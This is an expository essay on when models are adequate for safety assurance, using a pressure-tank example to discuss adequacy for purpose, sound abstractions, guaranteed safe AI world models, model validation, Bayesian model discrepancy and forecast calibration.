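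By this standard, the event tree is adequate for deciding how large a filter the vented gas needs, but not for deciding whether ruptures stay below the specification's limit of 2 in 10,000 a year. A cruder model can do better on some questions about rupture. If the analyst deletes the operator from the tree, the tank in the model ruptures whenever the valve sticks, or once in 1,000 years. This is enough to show that the rate is below once in 500 years whichever way the wiring runs, provided the figures for overpressure and the valve are right. However, the cruder model cannot help an owner decide whether to train the operator better.

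*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists handled doubts about CMIP6, an international collection of climate models. They gave some of the models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

When the harm is rare, the purpose needs careful wording. Suppose the purpose is to predict whether the tank will rupture next year. A model that always predicts no rupture is right in 999 years out of 1,000, so it counts as adequate even though it would be worthless for licensing. The purpose has to concern the rate itself, such as determining whether it is below 2 in 10,000 a year. Parker says that evaluators must often work out what success would mean before they judge a model. But the better wording makes success harder to check, because a rate, unlike a rupture, can't be observed directly.

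Adequacy also depends on whether users can get what they need from the model, not only on how well it matches its target. Parker gives the example of accurate equations that are too complicated for their users to extract an explanation from. She also discusses a study by Haasnoot and colleagues of water policy in the Dutch Rhine delta, where the model had to run fast enough for researchers to compare many policies within a five-year programme. Similarly, a simulation of the tank that takes a week to run is inadequate for an operator who has ten minutes to act.

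A model can be adequate because its errors cancel. Suppose overpressure really occurs 0.05 times a year and the valve really sticks 1 time in 50, but the event tree uses 0.1 and 1 in 100. Both inputs are wrong, yet their product still gives the right rupture rate. Parker concludes that an evaluator often cannot judge the parts of a model one at a time. However, a change to the system can stop the errors from cancelling. If the owner fits a new valve that sticks 1 time in 1,000, and the analyst correctly updates the valve's probability in the tree, the tree's rupture rate becomes twice the real one. Parker allows for this by letting the purpose include getting the answer for roughly the right reasons, which is a sensible requirement for any model that people will keep using after the system changes.

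Judging whether data are adequate for a purpose also requires knowing the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that this standard can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Valve records raise the same problem. A manufacturer who counts failures to price a warranty has no reason to record whether an alarm was silent at the time, but the analyst who later takes "1 in 100" from those records needs to know that.

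The philosopher Joel Katzav objected that Parker's standard is too demanding for climate models, because evaluators often cannot tell whether these models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins. Parker replies that evaluators can turn to an easier purpose, such as finding out what might happen. Similarly, an analyst who cannot defend any rupture rate for the tank may still be able to show that a burst disc, a thin plate that gives way at a set pressure and needs no sensor, would lower the rate. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a regulator whose rules require a number.

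### Closeness at every step

Adequacy for purpose does not come with a calculation. One way to get one is to require that every one-step prediction be close to the truth. Assume that the real system has transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ over the same states as the model $m$. The *total variation* distance between the two predictions is the largest disagreement about any set $B$ of next states:

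$$d(p, m) = \max_B \, \lvert p(B) - m(B) \rvert$$

If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ in every state and for every action, then for any event $E$ that can happen within $n$ steps,

$$\lvert P(E) - M(E) \rvert \;\le\; 1 - (1-\epsilon)^n \;\le\; n\epsilon$$

where $P$ and $M$ are the probabilities of $E$ in reality and in the model.

To see why, imagine running the system and the model side by side from the same state under the same policy. Because their next-state distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$, we can draw the two next states jointly so that they are identical with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The same argument applies at each later step as long as the runs still agree, so they agree for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The event $E$ can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs have separated, so its probabilities under the system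 and the model differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$.

Under this bound, a model must be very accurate at each step to show that a system meets a strict safety target. With $\epsilon$ = 0.000001 and $n$ = 1,000, the error can reach 0.001, which is ten times a safety target of 0.0001. For example, suppose the tank never ruptures in the model but really ruptures with probability 0.000001 at each step. After 1,000 steps the real probability of rupture is 0.0009995, almost the full error that the bound allows. To keep the error within the target, $\epsilon$ would have to be at most about one in ten million, and even then the error could equal the whole target, leaving no room for any risk that the model predicts.

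On the other hand, the bound treats an error in a state that the system rarely enters like an error in a state that it enters every day. A finer version uses the distance $\epsilon(s,a)$ in each state and weights it by how often the model goes there:

$$\lvert P(E) - M(E) \rvert \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_m\big[\epsilon(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

In the tank example, the model gives a 0.1 probability of rupture in the state "overpressure with the valve stuck", but with the dead-sensor wiring the true probability is 1. The distance is 0.9, so the simple bound is useless. But the model enters that state only 0.001 times a year. Multiplying the distance by that frequency gives 0.0009 a year, which is exactly the gap between the real rupture rate of 0.001 a year and the calculated rate of 0.0001.

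The finer bound shows which errors matter, but the analyst must still find out how large they are. This is hard for a state that the tank enters once in 1,000 years, because records of ordinary operation contain almost no data on it.

### Covering everything the system can do

A model can also be sufficient without being close to the truth, if it allows for everything the system might do. Dalrymple and colleagues define this property, a *sound abstraction*, as follows. Let $X$ be the set of detailed states and $f : X \to \Delta X$ the detailed dynamics. Let $A$ be a set of coarse states and $g : A \to \Delta A$ the coarse model. An abstraction relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}A$ assigns to each detailed state the set of coarse states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

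$$f \circ a \;\preceq\; a \circ g$$

Each side takes a detailed state to coarse states one step later, with the symbols read from left to right. On the left, the system takes a step and the analyst then translates the result into coarse terms. On the right, the analyst translates first and the coarse model then takes the step. The sign $\preceq$ means that the coarse model must allow every outcome the real system can produce. When the probabilities are uncertain, the model may have to allow a set of distributions.

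Suppose the tank's wall bursts at 12 bar. The pump can add at most 1 bar a minute, and a controller checks the pressure every minute and stops the pump at 8 bar or more. With the pump off, the pressure cannot rise. An engineer can replace the exact pressure with three bands:

| Band now | Bands possible a minute later |
|---|---|
| Below 8 bar | Below 8, or 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 bar | Below 8, or 8 to 9 |
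| Above 9 bar | Any |

In the table, a tank that starts below 8 bar never gets above 9, because neither of the lower bands leads there. The same is true of the real tank, because at each step a permitted move in the table covers the change in the real pressure. A real path to 12 bar would therefore need a matching path in the table, and the table has none. The bound holds even though the table describes the tank poorly, allowing the pressure to jump by a whole bar in either direction at any moment.

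A sound model can show that an outcome is impossible, but not that it is possible. If the table had allowed a path to 12 bar, the engineer could not conclude that the tank would ever burst, because the path might exist only in the table. A sound model can therefore fail to certify a safe system if it allows behavior that the system doesn't have. In the extreme case, a model in which any state can follow any other is a sound abstraction of every system, but it cannot certify any system as safe because it rules nothing out.

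Soundness is also brittle, because a sound abstraction protects completely only until the system does something the model excludes. If a heater fault raises the pressure while the pump is off, a move missing from the table, the proof no longer applies to the tank, even if the table has covered every minute of the previous ten years. Closeness degrades more gradually, as the errors grow.

### The chance that the model is wrong

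The guarantee of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ from Dalrymple and colleagues can reduce this brittleness if we redefine $\epsilon$ as the chance, at each step, that the world does something the model does not cover. But even a small $\epsilon$ leaves a weak guarantee over many steps. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001 and $n$ = 10,000, the guarantee is about 0.37.

The formula assumes that the chance of an uncovered step is at most $\epsilon$ *given that every earlier step was covered*. If $\epsilon$ is only the average error rate at each step, then with 10,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, every run of the system could contain exactly one error, and the guarantee would fall from 0.37 to zero. The bound $1 - n\epsilon$ holds in both cases.

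Errors can also be correlated across steps, and structural errors usually are. The tank's wiring does not change from day to day, so the model is either right about it every day or wrong about it every day. If the analyst assigns a 10% probability to the model having the wiring wrong, the model is right on every day with probability 0.9. Treating the 10% as an independent daily error rate would give $0.9^{365}$ after a year, which is practically zero and far too pessimistic. For this kind of error, it makes more sense to state one probability that the structure is wrong than to invent a rate per step.

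The value of $\epsilon$ can be estimated from observation, but a figure of one in a million with 95% confidence requires about three million steps without an error, and it applies only to conditions like those observed. An engineer can sometimes rule out a kind of error by inspection, for example by tracing the wiring. Where neither observation nor inspection can support the figure, it is somebody's judgment.

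### Whether known physics makes such models possible

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody can model the most dangerous systems well enough. Their argument is that proofs work on symbols with completely stated rules, which chemistry and biology lack. A prediction also needs a starting state, which may be harder to obtain than the rules. Proving a new virus harmless would apparently require simulating a human body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Even a perfect model of a machine's design does not establish that the physical machine matches the design.

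Dalrymple and colleagues use known physics to answer the point about missing rules. They say that physics is unfinished, but its best theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. They cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in everyday experience. He puts the limit of these theories at energies of about $10^{11}$ electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electron volts. The safety specification would then require that the system never leave the domain where the theories hold.

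Known physics rules out some exotic surprises, but the model of the tank still depends on tests of steel. Nobody can calculate the strength of a weld from particle physics, and physicists cannot reliably predict from quantum theory whether a new material will superconduct. Engineers measure how steel behaves, fit rules to the measurements and add a safety margin.

The laws are still useful without a full simulation. If a pump cannot deliver more than 10 bar, the engineer can prove, without simulating the gas, that the pump will never push the tank above 10 bar. The proof covers only the pump, so it does not rule out higher pressure from other causes, such as a fire under the tank.

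Engineering practice supports a weaker claim than the one about physics, namely that people can build sufficient models of things they design. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. They credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too. But the theory engineers now use for bridges contains no quantum mechanics, and few bridges collapse.

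The argument from missing starting data is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic. They propose to infer the missing facts about human cells from data, with conservative allowances for whatever remains unknown. How well this works depends on how tightly an analyst can bound the unknowns. If the tank's wall is between 9 and 11 millimetres thick, a proof can cover the whole range by assuming the thinnest wall, though the result will be somewhat pessimistic. If an analyst allowed for every state of a human body consistent with the data, the model would be sound, but hardly any new molecule could be proved harmless, so a gatekeeper that relied on the model would reject almost all of them.

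Advocates reply that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them easy. That is a good answer for tanks, chips and firewalls, but it helps little with harms that pass through bodies or societies, which nobody designed. Many of the harms that Dalrymple and colleagues most want to prevent are of this kind.

Proponents of world models argue that every safety strategy assumes something about the world, so if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. This follows only if minimal assumptions count as a world model. An engineer who has seen a valve open on 10,000 demands has good reason to expect it to open on the next, without knowing anything about its spring. The engineer does assume that the next demand will resemble the earlier ones, and one could call that a world model. A sceptic therefore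 has to grant that some assumption is unavoidable, but can still doubt that building a detailed model and proving things about it is the best way to use what people know.

### The scientific sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple had made a more ambitious claim in December 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published under his online name, davidad, proposed that people and AI systems build a world model and search for a policy that provably behaves well in it. The plan depends on his *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, which holds that people could train a world model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough" to end the period of acute danger from AI. A group of humans would also have to understand the model fully, the way people understand existing science.

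The hypothesis ties sufficiency to a purpose, as Parker recommends, but the purpose is vast. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which is based on conversations with Davidad, Kolly and Segerie report that he expected the model to be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They say that much of what people know is not in a form that a computer can use. The plan also relies on *infra-Bayesian* models, which work with sets of probability distributions, and in 2023 they knew of no simulation that had used such models. They also report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, that only three people in the world fully understood it. This is a difficulty because the hypothesis requires human understanding, although good software can spare its users much of the mathematics.

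On completeness, Kolly and Segerie argue that the model could start at quantum chemistry and ignore deeper physics, because an AI system that had passed the check would avoid risky physics experiments and nobody would need to predict their results. The argument is sound if the model can identify such experiments. It must represent where its domain ends, even though it need not predict what happens beyond that point. This is easy for the tank, where the limit is 9 bar and a gauge can measure the pressure. It is harder for an AI system that issues computer commands, because a harmless-looking command may exploit an undiscovered flaw in a machine that the model does not describe. A cautious model could reject every command that it cannot show to be harmless, but it is unclear how much useful work the system could then do.

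Quantum chemistry is a very low level at which to start modelling the world. Kolly and Segerie accept that nobody could simulate even a room from its molecules up, so the model would need coarser descriptions at most scales and rules for when to switch between them. They leave open how much of the biosphere and human civilisation it would have to include.

davidad thought that if any of the plan's hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for some failures. If nobody can build the model, or if it is so cautious that no policy passes, the project stops. But a model can also be finished, readable and wrong, and the verifier would then issue a false certificate, as it did for the tank. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated by his later programme at ARIA, whose common modelling language was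 still a goal in 2026, so the hypothesis remains untested at anything like its intended scale.

### Knowing which details matter

One objection applies to every standard of sufficiency. To show that a model is sufficient, an analyst has to show that the details it omits would not change the answer, which seems to require a fuller model that includes them. That model omits other details, so the analyst needs a still fuller one, and the series would end only with a complete model of the world.

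For many details the objection fails, because bounding an effect is easier than modelling it. The event tree treats the pressure as equal throughout the tank, although the gas at the bottom carries the weight of the gas above. Air at 10 bar weighs about 12 kilograms per cubic metre. In a tank 2 metres tall, the difference in pressure between top and bottom is

$$12 \times 9.8 \times 2 \approx 235 \text{ pascals}$$

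or about 0.002 bar. If the wall has even a tenth of a bar to spare, the engineer can drop the effect without any model of how the gas moves. The series ends as soon as the bound on an omitted detail is smaller than the margin in the answer.

A direct test can also end the regress. Parker gives the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's output from a wind farm. Scientists can find out whether it is accurate enough by waiting a day and comparing its prediction with the actual output. They don't want to wait for a reactor leak to test a model of one, so they might check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. If the land there is flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, they have to decide how much the hills matter. This is another question about omitted details, so the regress returns for the accidents that people most want to model.

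Parker points out that a model may do well on a test because all its errors are small or because large errors cancel. These explanations lead to different expectations about how well the model's parts should match the data, so an evaluator needs some idea of why the model works before interpreting that match.

The objection is strongest for details that nobody has thought of. An engineer who suspected corrosion could measure the tank's wall and bound the loss of strength in an afternoon. But the weight of the gas, the valve records and the wiring diagram give the engineer no reason to measure the wall.

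## Comparing the model with physical measurements

Measurements can reveal that a model omits something nobody had considered, as long as the engineer interprets the mismatch correctly. For example, if corrosion has thinned the tank's wall, the wall will stretch more at 8 bar than a model that leaves out corrosion predicts.

### Verification, parameter fitting and validation

In its standards for computer models, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) also separates verification, which checks the calculation, from validation. It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. A third activity, *parameter fitting*, is adjusting the model's numbers to improve its agreement with experiments. ASME calls this "calibration".

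Mistaking parameter fitting for validation can be dangerous. In a simple model of the tank, the stretch of the wall and the bursting pressure follow

$$\text{stretch} \propto \frac{p\,r}{t\,E}, \qquad p_{\text{burst}} = \frac{S\,t}{r}$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the tank's radius, $t$ the wall's thickness, $E$ the stiffness of the steel and $S$ its strength. Suppose corrosion has removed a fifth of the thickness, so the wall stretches 25% more than predicted. The engineer blames the steel and lowers $E$ by a fifth, and the model then matches the measurements at every test pressure. But the formula for bursting doesn't contain $E$. The model still gives 12 bar, while the real tank would burst at 9.6.

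Presenting that match as validation would use the same data twice. New measurements of stretch wouldn't help either, because stretch depends only on the product $tE$, so a thin wall of normal steel can give the same readings as a full-thickness wall of softer steel. An ultrasonic gauge would distinguish the two by measuring thickness directly, but the engineer has no apparent reason to use one.

Verification is easier than validation. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can perform verification with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

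### The argument that validation is impossible

In the early 1990s, US agencies were using groundwater models to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and modellers often described such models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system.

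1. To verify a claim is to establish that it is true. This is possible only in a *closed system*, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. Someone who plans to stay home and write if it rains may go out in the rain because their mother has died. The statement of the plan was sincere but incomplete.
2. Models of natural systems are never closed. A groundwater model needs figures for rock that nobody has drilled, it averages over pores too small to represent, and even the measurements depend on assumptions.
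3. When a prediction fails, the failure often doesn't reveal whether the main hypothesis or a supporting assumption is wrong.
4. When a prediction succeeds, a different model could have produced the same output, or two errors may have cancelled without anyone noticing.
5. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is therefore a fallacy, known in logic as affirming the consequent.

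Agreement with observations can still *confirm* a model, or make it more probable, and a large and varied set of observations confirms it more strongly. Oreskes and colleagues use "verification" in a much stronger sense than ASME's standards do. They accept that people can verify an algorithm, because formal systems are closed.

They also criticise a common practice in hydrology, where modellers fit a model to half of their data and "verify" it on the other half. The model usually matches the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust its parameters again, which means the second half has also been used for fitting.

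Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that the logical part of the argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no reason to distrust a groundwater model more than a bridge calculation. Their evidence about how models have performed is more telling. They cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of "validated" groundwater models with later events. None of the models had made accurate predictions, even though models of this kind often match past data well. Five is a small number, but people had been prepared to rely on these forecasts.

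### What a stated use does and doesn't settle

One reply is that ASME defines validation as a matter of degree and ties it to an intended use. An engineer who validates a model in this sense claims only that it is accurate enough for a particular job, not that it is true, which is close to what Parker recommends. The dispute is therefore partly about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible, and they can't all have meant the same thing by it.

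Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. One group working on the repository proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, namely showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang suggested that if no model could meet the required accuracy, the requirement could be relaxed to something plausible. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is plausible and acceptable.

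These are fair questions, but they concern how much risk to accept, and a regulator can answer them in public. A harder problem remains when the stated use lies outside the test conditions. An engineer may show that the tank model predicts stretch to within 2% at 8 bar, but the intended use is to predict what happens at 12 bar. The thin-wall and soft-steel models predict the same stretch at 8 bar but make different predictions about bursting. Stating the use narrows the claim, but the engineer still has no measurements at 12 bar.

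### Model discrepancy

A statistical method for handling structural error comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), where "calibration" again means parameter fitting. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$z_i = \zeta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th measurement, and $x_i$ describes the measurement conditions, such as pressure. $\zeta(x_i)$ is the true value under those conditions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error. $\eta(x_i, \theta)$ is the model's output when its adjustable numbers are $\theta$. $\delta(x_i)$ is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between the true value and the model's output when $\theta$ has its best value.

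Averaging many measurements at the same pressure shrinks the random error $\varepsilon$ but does not change $\delta$. Ordinary parameter fitting omits $\delta$, so the fit shifts $\theta$ to absorb part of the model's structural error. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding $\delta$ when the differences between the data and the fitted model form a smooth or correlated pattern as conditions change.

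Nobody knows the function $\delta$ in advance, so the analyst gives it a probability distribution. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over curves. In the usual version, the average across curves is zero at every input, and each curve tends to have similar values at nearby inputs.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) tested this method on an invented machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The model says that work is proportional to effort, but the real machine loses some to friction:

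$$\eta(x, \beta) = \beta x, \qquad \zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

The true value of $\beta$ is 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort. In a lecture, O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gave the estimates that result from ignoring the discrepancy. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, they are:

| Number of measurements | Estimate of $\beta$ | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
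|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | Infinite |

More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts measured. For the same machine, it settles at 0.529 instead of 0.565 when the efforts are between 2 and 6. A plot of the errors might not reveal the problem because, according to O'Hagan, it takes a lot of data to see any curve in the machine's behaviour.

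Adding a Gaussian process for $\delta$ improves predictions within the range of the data. With measurements between 0 and 4, the prediction at $x = 1.5$ is right and becomes more precise as data accumulate. The estimate of $\beta$ becomes much less certain, as it should, but still misses 0.65.

Extrapolation remains a problem. Extra measurements between 0 and 4 don't improve the prediction at $x = 6$. O'Hagan judges that prediction acceptable, but predictions get worse at higher efforts. Far from the data, the measurements provide no information about $\delta$, so the Gaussian process returns to its average of zero and only the straight line remains. A line with slope 0.565 predicts 11.3 units of work at $x = 20$, where the machine delivers 6.5.

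Knowing the true efficiency would not fix this unless the analyst also knew how friction grows. At $x = 6$ the machine delivers 3.0 units. The correct slope gives a prediction of 3.9, which is further off than the 3.4 that the wrong slope of 0.565 gives.

The cause is that for any slope $\beta$, even 0.3, some curve $\delta$ makes up the difference exactly. Even perfect data at efforts between 0 and 4 therefore cannot determine which pair is right without outside knowledge. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency by giving $\delta$ a more realistic prior. They required $\delta$ to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as an engineer who understood friction might expect.

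*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) proves a general version of this. Under technical assumptions, the estimates converge on the true parameters if the analyst knows the total discrepancy over each of as many regions as there are parameters. An analyst who knew those totals would already understand much of what the model leaves out.

Including the discrepancy can still help without such knowledge. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) simulated several people's blood flow with one model and fitted a simpler one to the simulated data. Ignoring the discrepancy underestimated both physical parameters. Including it gave ranges that contained the true values for every individual, though some ranges were wide. Assuming the same discrepancy for everyone reduced the uncertainty by 34% for one parameter and 47% for the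 other.

### The area between two distributions

Many models predict a distribution instead of a single value, so a validation measure has to compare distributions. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg described one in 2008. Let $F(x)$ be the model's probability that the quantity is at most $x$, and let $S_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ measurements that are at most $x$. The measure is the area between the two curves:

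$$d(F, S_n) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lvert F(x) - S_n(x) \rvert \, dx$$

Suppose the supplier made some tanks from weaker steel, and in the model a new tank bursts at either 12 or 14 bar with equal probability. The owner pumps up four spare tanks until they burst, at 11, 12, 13 and 14 bar.

| Pressure range (bar) | Model's probability of having burst | Share of test tanks burst | Gap × width (bar) |
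|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 12 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 to 13 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 13 to 14 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two curves agree everywhere else, so the area is 0.5 bar. Because the result is in bar, an engineer can compare it directly with the safety margin. The area also reveals errors that comparing averages would miss. If the tanks had burst at 11, 13, 13 and 15 bar, their average would equal the model's average of 13, but the area would be 1 bar.

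The area doesn't depend on the direction of the error. Tanks that burst at 12, 13, 14 and 15 bar would also give an area of 0.5 bar, although they are stronger than predicted and the first set was weaker. With few tests, even a perfect model gives a large area. If the owner tests one tank and it bursts at 12 bar, which is possible under the model, the area is 1 bar. An engineer should therefore compare the area with what a correct model would typically give for the same number of tests.

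For risk analysis, the area's most serious weakness is that a small value is only weak evidence about rare failures in the tails of the distribution, though it is good evidence about typical behaviour. Suppose 1 tank in 1,000 has a cracked weld and bursts at 8 bar instead of 12. Leaving cracked welds out of the model adds only $0.001 \times 4 = 0.004$ bar to the area, even with unlimited tests. But if the tanks normally run near 8 bar, cracked welds could cause most of the ruptures.

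### From parts to the whole, and from tests to accidents

Testing components is cheaper than testing a whole plant, but a model that matches the tests of each component can still be wrong about the plant. Separate maintenance records for the tank's valve and operator could not have revealed the model's error, which was to miss that both depended on the same sensor.

Oreskes and colleagues point to a related problem, that some properties don't add up. Geologists typically measure how easily water flows through a small piece of rock, while a model may need the value for a block a kilometre wide. Suppose a block consists of equally thick layers with conductivities of 1 and 100. Water flowing along the layers meets an effective conductivity of 50.5, the ordinary average. Water flowing across them has to pass through the slow layers, and the effective value is

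$$\frac{2}{\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 1.98$$

Even with perfect measurements of every layer, the answer would therefore remain uncertain by a factor of about 25 until someone found out how the layers are arranged.

Tests of the whole system can catch such errors, but they are rarely run under accident conditions. A realistic accident test may destroy the plant or endanger people, and the accident may involve several faults that seldom occur together. Most measurements come from normal operation, so the model has to extrapolate to accidents.

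O'Hagan's second example, an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools, illustrates the danger. The true temperature peaks at 12.2 units at time 2.24. A plausible but wrong model, fitted to 91 measurements up to time 1, predicted a peak of 19.4 units at time 5.0, with a standard deviation of only 1.55 units for the height. Fitting the model to measurements up to time 4 gave a predicted peak of 11.85, much closer to the true value. But the estimate of the initial heating rate got worse (12.8, when the true value was 10), because one wrong formula was being fitted to both the rise and the fall.

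Steel can behave in the same way. Its stretch is proportional to the load until the metal yields, and then it stretches much more for each extra bar of pressure. Measurements below the yield point fit a straight line very well but contain almost no information about where the line ends. Engineers can find this out by bursting a spare tank, but the result won't tell them where the line ends for a tank that has rusted for 20 years.

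Oreskes and colleagues disagreed with the repository group about how widely to test a model. The group thought tests in areas unrelated to compliance wasted resources and could lead people to reject adequate models. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that this may sometimes be true, but argued that success under varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model and that failures help to locate its limits. Their advice is better for accidents. When nobody can test the condition of interest, confidence has to come from understanding the mechanism, and varied tests examine it more thoroughly than repeated ones.

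### Checking a model in a new environment

Engineers can sometimes take measurements in the new conditions before they rely on the model there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for machines that steer by camera. A neural network estimates the machine's position from images, and its errors can change with the lighting or weather.

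The method first divides the possible states into small tiles and records the network's estimates in each. It then gives each kind of estimate a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If 20 of 200 estimates in a tile fall in one band, a standard 95% interval for that band's probability is about 6% to 15%, and Peper and colleagues widen it to allow for the number of bands. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a world model whose transition probabilities are ranges. A model checker finds the least favourable probabilities within those ranges and computes a lower bound, $1-\beta$, on the chance of safe behaviour. The guarantee has two layers:

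$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\,\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - \beta\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The inner probability is about what the machine does on one run, while the outer probability is about whether the training data produced ranges that contain the true probabilities.

In a new environment, the engineers collect data and use Bayes' rule to update a belief about the error probabilities in each tile. They draw many sets of probabilities from that belief and calculate the fraction that fall inside the old ranges. If the whole new system lies within the old model with probability $1-\gamma$, then $1-\gamma$ replaces $1-\alpha$ in the guarantee. The engineers can reuse the safety proof once they have estimated the probability that it still applies.

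Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates in each. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the proven chance of success ranged from 0.69 at the far corner to 0.84 near the target. For the validation test, they ran the agent 1,000 times in each of several environments, some with a constant bias in the agent's estimates of the target's position.

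| Environment | Actual success rate | Validation score $1-\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, four datasets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units, ten datasets | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 in every case |

The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy, because counting failures in 1,000 runs would make a shift that halves the success rate obvious. Peper and colleagues excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45, where an engineer would most need the method, because they couldn't conclusively label these environments as inside or outside the model.

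The second experiment used a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, with a camera to estimate its position. The model had 1,008 tiles, and the proven chance of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991 from certain starting states. In one of these, the car started at position 0.2 at its top speed of 0.07 per step. If it kept that speed, it would reach the goal at 0.45 in only about four steps.

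In both experiments the model covered all the real trajectories, but it also allowed many transitions that the real system never made. These extra transitions affect the probabilities that can be proven. In a separate test with the first agent, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the proven chance of success from 0.036 to 0.9998, while the validation score fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

The theorem also requires the new system to lie inside the model in *every* tile at once, but the reported score is the median across tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data get very low scores, which would make the minimum uninformative. A median of 0.78 means that half the tiles score 0.78 or less. The method updates each tile separately, so the probability that all of them fit is the product of their scores. If the data covered only 100 tiles, that product would be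 at most $0.78^{50}$, or about 4 in a million. The median may be a useful warning, but it cannot serve as the $1-\gamma$ in the guarantee.

The method also assumes that the machine's controller and physical dynamics are known, so the new data test only the camera and the neural network. If the new environment has icy roads, the car could slide while the network estimates its position perfectly and the validation score stays high.

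## Testing stated probabilities against outcomes

If a model gives the pressure tank a 1 in 10,000 chance of rupturing this year and the tank ruptures, the model may still be right, because events with that probability sometimes happen. A single outcome can refute only a stated probability of 0 or 1, so testing the values in between takes many outcomes. Suppose an engineer gives each of 100 valves a 10% chance of sticking, and 30 of them stick. Either the 10% is wrong or the valves don't fail independently, because if both assumptions held, a result that extreme would have a probability below one in a million. The engineer can't tell from the count alone which assumption failed.

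### Calibration and sharpness

Stated probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days they give an 80% chance, and so on. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) uses this common example and cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated.

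Calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose that a quarter of days are unsettled, with a 90% chance of rain, and the rest are settled, with a 10% chance, so that it rains on 30% of all days. One forecaster uses weather charts to identify the type of day and says 90% or 10% accordingly. Another says 30% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can help someone decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors on a given day.

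The second forecaster's predictions lack *sharpness*, which is how concentrated a forecast is on particular outcomes. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so someone who tosses a coin each day to choose between 0% and 100% makes perfectly sharp forecasts that are wrong half the time. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

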